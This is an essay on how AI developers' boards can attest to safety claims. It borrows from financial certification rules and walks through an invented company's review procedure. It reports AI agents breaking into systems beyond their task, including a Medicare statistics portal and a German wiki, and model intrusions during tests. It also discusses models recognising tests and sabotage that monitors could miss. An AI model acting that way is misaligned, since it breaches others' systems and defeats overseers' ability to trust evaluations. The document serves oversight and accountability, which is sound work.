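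Four fairly good reasons can add up to a very good one if they are independent, just as 300 different attacks provide more evidence than ten versions each of 30 attacks. But if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, the reassuring test results for the new models and the record of the old ones could both be misleading for the same reason. A director can ask which single mistake would undermine the most claims without understanding how the company trains its models. The board can then attest that it asked this question and considered the answer. Its signature gives little assurance if directors don't read the safety case, as the Nimrod reviewers didn't.

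Many arguments that an AI model is safe rest on what it cannot do. Apollo noted that GPT-5.3-Codex's stronger sabotage skills may reduce confidence in such arguments. As models improve, developers will have to rely more on showing that safeguards work, and even 300 tests without a failure leave a lot of uncertainty about that.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs. A case written that early could cover internal testing, where the Hugging Face attack began. But nobody can test the finished model before training, so the developer would have to argue from smaller or earlier models and from the controls around the run.

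A board can attest to the controls on a training run more easily than to the character of a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements for it. Its directors could have signed a statement that certain networks, listed by name, were isolated on that date, that monitoring was on, and that a named person could stop the run if certain events occurred. The statement would consist of facts and promises, and experts would separately judge whether the controls were strong enough.

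### What finance asks people to sign

Financial regulators have spent years working out who should sign what. Their rules divide the job in several ways.

| Rule | Who makes the statement | What they state | If something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | Chief executive and finance chief, every quarter | To their knowledge, the report has no material falsehood or omission; they have evaluated the controls | They must tell the auditor and audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud by managers |
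| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | Management, every year, with an auditor's separate opinion at larger companies | Whether the controls over financial reporting are effective | Management can't call them effective if there is a material weakness |
| New York Part 500, on cybersecurity | The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer, every year | The company materially complied during the previous year | They file an acknowledgement of non-compliance instead |
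| New York Part 504, on monitoring suspicious transactions | The board or senior officers, every year | They reviewed the evidence and, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complies | The company must document areas that need material improvement and its plans to fix them |
| UK Corporate Governance Code, Provision 29 | The board, in the annual report | Whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date | It describes the controls that failed and what the company is doing about them |

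Executives who vouch only for what they know have a reason to know as little as possible. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses this by also making them responsible for controls that bring important information to them. AI attestations will have the same problem. An AI developer's chief executive could sign two similar statements, one that they know of no material error in the model report and another that they have checked the company's process for reporting such errors to them.

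Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is harder to copy because it relies on accounting standards that have no agreed equivalent in AI safety. Accountants have detailed rules for deciding whether a figure is wrong, and they define a material weakness as a flaw in a company's controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of missing a material error. AI developers haven't agreed on the failure rate at which a biological-weapons filter stops being effective. Until they do, a board that declares its safeguards "effective" should state the measure it used.

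The most useful feature of Part 500 for AI is the option to admit non-compliance. The company names each requirement it did not meet, describes the failure, and gives a timetable for fixing it or confirms that it already has. If a form only allows "we complied", an executive who knows of one failure must either make a false statement or not file. If OpenAI had faced a form that allowed exceptions in February 2026, it could have listed the disputed safeguards as one without conceding that its reading was wrong.

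Part 504 is the only rule in the table that lets a board pass a formal resolution for the regulator. The regulator first proposed that a senior compliance officer certify the programme, with a warning of criminal penalties for a false certificate. The final rule dropped that warning and allowed the board to act instead of the officer. The standard resolution includes the basis for the directors' signatures, which is their review of reports and opinions from officers, staff and outsiders.

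New York's Department of Financial Services wrote both rules, so if its new AI office asks frontier developers for signatures, officials can start with forms their colleagues already use.

The board declaration in Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code comes closest to an attestation by directors that controls work. The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so most of the first declarations will appear in 2027. The board decides which controls are material, and a company can depart from the provision if it explains why. The code doesn't require an outside auditor to check the declaration.

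The declaration under the British rule covers only one date, a weakness that would matter for AI. Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. In a declaration dated 30 June 2026, the board could have called those filters effective without mentioning the eleven months they were off. An AI board should attest to a period and list any gaps within it.

### Do signatures make statements more accurate?

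Sarbanes-Oxley provides the best evidence on this question, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Congress introduced the signed certificates in 2002 along with tougher penalties and a new regulator for auditors, while companies were still reacting to the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Researchers can't easily separate the effect of a signature from the effects of these other changes.

Investors seem to have valued some early certifications of company accounts. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that bank shares rose when chief executives certified the accounts, particularly at banks that outsiders found hard to understand. That is mildly encouraging for AI, where outsiders also understand little. But *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) looked at a wider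 range of companies and found no clear reaction.

Companies' reports on their internal controls are informative. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2008) found that companies reporting weak controls also had less reliable accounts. The accounts improved at companies whose auditors confirmed that the problems had been fixed. This supports having someone other than the signatory check the work.

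Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses at the time. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Wu found that, after a correction, companies that had disclosed weaknesses were more likely to face lawsuits and lose managers than companies that had not. An executive who knew this would have a good reason to report no weaknesses.

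People may also shift their misconduct to areas the certificate doesn't cover. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after Sarbanes-Oxley passed, companies manipulated earnings less through accounting estimates and more through business decisions, such as cutting useful spending to meet a profit target. If AI boards attested only to released models, developers might leave more of the risk in models they use internally.

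Cautious boilerplate is also a serious danger. American regulators fix the wording of the section 302 certificate, so investors learn almost nothing from reading one. Any benefit comes from inside the company, where executives often make their subordinates sign similar statements first. This can reveal a problem, or it can just add paperwork.

AI developers' boards can mostly choose how to word their attestations, and their lawyers will probably suggest something like "the board believes, based on information provided by management, that the company's safeguards are reasonably designed". Directors can test such a statement by asking whether a careless developer's board could sign it just as honestly. A careless developer's board could sign this one, so a regulator should give it no weight. That board would find it much harder to honestly sign a statement that the company's filters ran on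 every listed platform for the whole quarter, with two named exceptions.

Signatures therefore seem worth requiring for claims that could turn out false and that someone else will check. For broad judgements about risk, requiring a board's signature is more likely to make the drafting cautious than to improve the judgement, and the expert's name, reasons and degree of confidence would be more useful. Regulators also need to avoid the pattern that Rice, Weber and Wu found, which they could do by fining a developer much less for a failure it listed in its own attestation than for the same failure when an auditor discovers it.

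## Approving, recording and correcting a safety statement

Once a board knows which claims it can sign, it still has to review a long draft before the release date and, afterwards, find out when any claim in it stops being true. The AI laws mostly let the company choose the procedure. Hollin AI, a developer invented for this example, uses a procedure that borrows from finance and the nuclear industry.

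### Thirty days at an invented company

Hollin plans to release a model on day 30. The company has signed the EU code, so its model report must reach the AI Office by that day. Hollin's safety committee has three independent directors.

On day 1 the safety lead freezes the draft and copies every claim into a *claim register*, a table with one row per claim. Each row names an owner, who must be a person and not a team, and links to the evidence. It also gives the model version and the date someone last checked the claim. The owners find evidence for all but nine of the draft's 160 claims. The safety lead deletes the nine, most of which contain a word that nobody could define, such as "robust".

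On day 10 the people who ran the tests sign *sub-certifications*, short statements confirming that the draft describes their own work correctly. On the form they list the runs they left out, identify the result they trust least and state whether anyone asked them to change a conclusion. Management and the committee's secretary receive each form at the same time, so an executive can't hold back an awkward one.

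These forms can become a way of passing blame down to a junior engineer, so Hollin asks people to vouch only for work they did themselves. The forms can also be false. At Davis-Besse, the engineer who had filmed the reactor head approved letters that misdescribed his own inspection. On day 14, Hollin's internal auditors therefore trace 15 randomly chosen claims, and every claim on which the release depends, back to the original records. The external auditor sends its open findings, which are problems it has reported that haven't been fixed. The secretary notes each finding beside the claims it affects, and no claim with an open finding can get unconditional approval.

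The directors receive the papers on day 16 and hold a three-hour challenge session on day 22. They concentrate on about a dozen claims that have an exception, an open finding or a bearing on the release, so most claims are not discussed. An engineer from another team argues that each disputed claim is false, and the claim's owner responds. The engineer changes with each report so that nobody gets a reputation for blocking releases. Executives leave for the last 45 minutes.

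The committee votes on day 24. Four of its decisions turn out differently.

| Claim in the draft | What the committee learned | Decision | What Hollin files |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We tested the release version for help with biological weapons and report every run" | Internal audit matched the report to the testing system's log, including two abandoned runs | Approved | The claim as drafted |
| "Our filters block requests for weapons in every language we support" | Testers covered 9 of the 38 languages | Narrowed | Results for nine named languages, and a statement that nobody has tested the other 29 |
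| "We can shut the model down within five minutes at any hour" | The external auditor found that every drill had taken place in working hours | Approved on a condition | The claim, if a night drill succeeds by day 28; otherwise only the daytime result |
| "Our monitors would detect sabotage by the model during unattended work" | The head of monitoring noted that half the tests used old monitors; new tests finish on day 41 | Refused | A statement that Hollin doesn't yet know and has switched off unattended work |

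The condition on the shutdown claim has a deadline, a pass mark and fallback wording, so nobody has to reopen the argument. The night drill on day 26 takes eleven minutes because the engineer on call lacks a permission the drill requires. Hollin grants the permission and repeats the drill the next night. This time it takes four minutes, and Hollin reports both results.

On day 29 a lawyer tidies the text by replacing the names of the nine languages with "major languages". The secretary compares the final text with the version the committee approved and restores the names. Edits like this are usually well meant, but they can undo a decision that the directors spent an hour making.

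On day 30, the heads of testing and safeguards sign for their results, and the chief executive signs for the company. The committee's chair attests to what the committee read, asked and decided. Hollin then files the report and keeps the register with the unredacted copy.

### When the release date arrives before the evidence

Before the vote, Hollin's head of product had proposed deleting the claim about sabotage. Deleting it would have made the report accurate, but the model would still have worked unattended without the evidence Hollin's framework requires. A committee that refuses a claim should also ask whether the release depends on that claim.

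Hollin settled in advance who makes which decisions about a release. The chief executive can postpone a release or remove a feature without asking anyone. Only the committee can let a release go ahead with less evidence than planned, and it must write down its reasons. Neither can skip a test that the published framework requires without first changing the framework. If nobody decides, the company does not release the model. Directors at a company like Anthropic, where executives normally decide on releases, may not have the committee's power, but they can still decline to attest.

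Testers can nearly always find a use for another month, so this rule could give them a veto over every launch. Hollin agrees on the list of required tests before drafting starts. A tester who later wants to add a test has to explain which decision the result could change.

OpenAI has put a release date ahead of a safety warning at least once, if unnamed employees are right. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times account of two employees who emailed executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no extra security after the warning.

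OpenAI followed the evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, a vice-president at the company, told British MPs that the model "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The MPs could usefully have asked him who made the final decision about the model.

### What the record should contain

The minutes should let a stranger work out what the directors had in front of them and why they voted as they did. Hollin's entry on the language claim reads:

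> The committee had the test plan, the results and audit finding 4. Ms Lund asked why 29 languages were untested. The head of safeguards said the company had no qualified testers for them. The committee relied on her for the results in nine languages and did not rely on anyone for the rest. It approved the claim for the nine languages. Mr Reyes voted against, because he wanted the model switched off in the other languages. The majority thought that disclosure and account monitoring were enough until testing finishes in May.

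The entry names the expert and the subject on which the committee relied on her. Delaware's protection for directors who rely on others depends on both details. The entry also records a dissent that may seem right in June.

A thin record would read "The committee reviewed the report and, after discussion, approved it." A reader couldn't tell from this how long the discussion lasted. Shareholders who inspect such minutes may persuade a court that the directors hardly discussed safety, as Boeing's shareholders did.

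Cautious lawyers can produce a long record that is useless because readers cannot tell from it whether the directors were careful or inattentive. They draft the minutes before the meeting, replace each question with "the directors made inquiries and management responded to their satisfaction", and leave out disagreements. Directors who see their questions disappear from the minutes may also stop asking them.

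A recorded question about the warning on the slides, with a sensible answer, would have helped Clovis's directors, though the lawyers are right that a plaintiff can quote a recorded doubt.

### Legal privilege and the regulator

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. After an incident, a company that expects to be sued will often have its lawyers commission the investigation, hoping to keep the report from plaintiffs. The privilege can also keep the report from a regulator who has good reason to read it. If the company voluntarily gives the regulator the report, most US federal courts treat the privilege as lost against everyone else, including plaintiffs. The company therefore has a reason to be less open with the regulator.

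Commissioning a report through lawyers doesn't always protect it from disclosure. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged for the report, but the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons and had shared this one with regulators and its accountant.

Privilege covers what people tell their lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a test log doesn't become privileged because a lawyer has read it. Hollin's engineers write a factual report for safety purposes, which the regulator can see, and its lawyers put their advice in a separate memo. The factual report may still help a plaintiff, but hiding the facts from the regulator may do the company more harm later. Directors can normally read the company's privileged advice, so privilege is a poor reason to keep a document from the committee.

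OpenAI has had two disputes with Congress over information it withheld. Casar (2026) told Altman on 2 September that the company's reply about its cybersecurity incidents was "insufficient" and left out the logs he had requested. A week later Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the Hugging Face attack and demanded records by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. It isn't clear that OpenAI withheld the information because of privilege in either case. A board committee that had read the missing material could at least judge whether the company had a good reason to withhold it.

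### What reopens a statement

The EU code requires a company to update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code leaves the company to decide how to detect this, and Hollin has four triggers for doing so.

| What happens | Who tells the committee's chair | How fast | What Hollin does with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
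| A model exceeds its authorised limits, or someone gets dangerous help from it | Head of security | Within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion | Rechecks every claim about containment, monitoring and misuse |
| Hollin changes the model, its tools or the places where people can use it | Release manager | Before the change goes live | Suspends claims about the old version until their owners recheck them |
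| A safeguard fails or turns out to be off somewhere | The claim's owner | Within 24 hours | Corrects the claim and states how long the gap lasted |
| An employee reports that a filed claim is wrong | Whoever runs the reporting channel, without going through management | Within 24 hours | Has someone outside the owner's team investigate |

Once Hollin has good reason to think a filed claim is wrong, it tells the regulator within two working days, a limit it took from the American nuclear rules. It uses the same limit for notifying an organisation whose systems a model has entered. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents apply separately, and some are shorter.

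By contrast, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in October that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident, but he didn't commit to a deadline. *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, in The Straits Times, also reports him explaining that some governments want a deep analysis and others want to know at once. Some early warnings will be wrong, and an agency that gets dozens of them may stop reading carefully. But under OpenAI's rule the company decides when it is confident, so it can investigate for weeks without being late. Hollin deals with this by sending a short first notice with what it knows, what it doesn't know and the date of the next update.

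Staff reports need the most protection, because employees may know about a problem long before the company admits it. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters had reported it. Nolan (2026) adds that unnamed employees acknowledged they had known for weeks. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman in October to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed.

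There should also be a check when someone who signed a sub-certification leaves. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the merits of the dismissals, a committee would want someone else to confirm any findings that depended on those two.

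### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent was researching how much the Australian government spends per person in Victoria on medicines for skin conditions. When it couldn't find the answer, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. The portal doesn't hold individual patients' records.

Most of the dates below come from documents released in Australia's parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises. The account of the 1 September meeting comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian article that relays Guardian Australia's reporting.

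| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access internally |
| 1 September | Altman meets Australia's deputy prime minister; nobody raises the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox where the public can send security tips |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, see the email in a daily check |
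| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister discloses it publicly |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises and publishes a fuller account |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, tells a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough" |

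OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. At the inquiry, Kwon said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), so OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing it.

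Under Hollin's rules, the committee's chair would have known by 13 August and Australia by 14 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. The rules would not have shortened the 54 days between the break-in and OpenAI's internal record of it, because staff cannot report a break-in they have not noticed. OpenAI now says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. That is another claim about a control, so a register should show who tested it and how.

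The email may have slowed the response as well. OpenAI described the subject as a "security vulnerability", and the agency at first treated it much like any other tip and rated the impact as low. Australian officials also took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. A developer can reduce such delays by keeping a list of named contacts in each government and saying in the first line of its report that its own model broke in.

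OpenAI's statements about what the model had accessed also changed. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. On 18 September officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister. Ten days later OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia, according to the account reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI may have learned more by then, or used the word "credentials" differently. It may also have corrected the point privately, since it held several discussions with the agency on 19 September. A correction procedure should ensure that everyone who received the earlier statement is told of the change, including those who received it second-hand, as the minister did.

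TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* notes that OpenAI later added a state fire-history service to its list of affected systems. OpenAI also had to revisit a smaller point, whether staff had used AI to write the email. Kwon told the inquiry he didn't think so but would check. Guardian Australia then reported that the legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final version. Kwon was right to say he was unsure. Using AI to draft a notice is fine, but someone with access to the evidence still had to check the line about credentials.

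Much less is known about OpenAI's directors. The company's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching older activity after that attack. The committee might have heard about the breach in August, but reports of the tabled documents and of Kwon's testimony don't show when, or whether, it did. Nor is it clear whether Altman knew about the breach when he met the deputy prime minister. The inquiry could settle both questions by asking when the committee and Altman each first learned of it.

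### Anthropic's three intrusions and a fourth

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in its Risk Report of 14 August, partly because of incidents in such tests. It disclosed a fourth intrusion in early September but left the rating unchanged in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

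The change in August is what a correction procedure should produce, because new incidents led the company to reconsider an old judgement and publish the result. The September system card doesn't show whether Anthropic reconsidered the rating after the fourth intrusion and kept it, or just carried it over. One more incident of a familiar kind may not justify a different rating, but Anthropic could have made clear in one dated sentence whether it had reconsidered.

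The July disclosure wasn't necessarily false either, since Anthropic may have found only three by then. But people tend to treat a count as complete. Hollin would also state which records it had searched, for what period and how, so that a later discovery would add to the statement rather than appear to contradict it.

The same applies to Anthropic's statement to the Australian inquiry. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked". The claim is carefully limited, and the committee could judge its value by asking how Anthropic had looked.

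Anthropic has promised to alert its board promptly when staff report serious rule-breaking, but this doesn't clearly cover an intrusion that the company finds in its own logs. It is unclear what the safety and risk committee knew before each disclosure, or whether it asked for a wider search after July.

### Questions to ask before voting

1. Which sentences would do the most harm if they were wrong, and who owns each one?
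2. What exceptions did the people who ran the tests write on their forms?
3. Which runs, platforms, languages and model versions does the evidence leave out?
4. Which audit findings are still open, and which claims do they affect?
5. Who in the company disagrees most strongly, and have we heard from that person directly?
6. Does the release depend on a claim that we are narrowing or refusing?
7. If we approve something on a condition, who checks it, by when, and what do we file if it fails?
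8. On whom am I relying for each judgement, and do I have any reason to doubt them on that subject?
9. What has the company redacted or called privileged, and has a director read it?
10. What has happened since the company collected this evidence?
11. Has anyone edited the text since we last saw it?
12. If this statement stops being true next month, who will tell us, and who will tell the regulator?
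13. Would the minutes show a stranger why I voted as I did?
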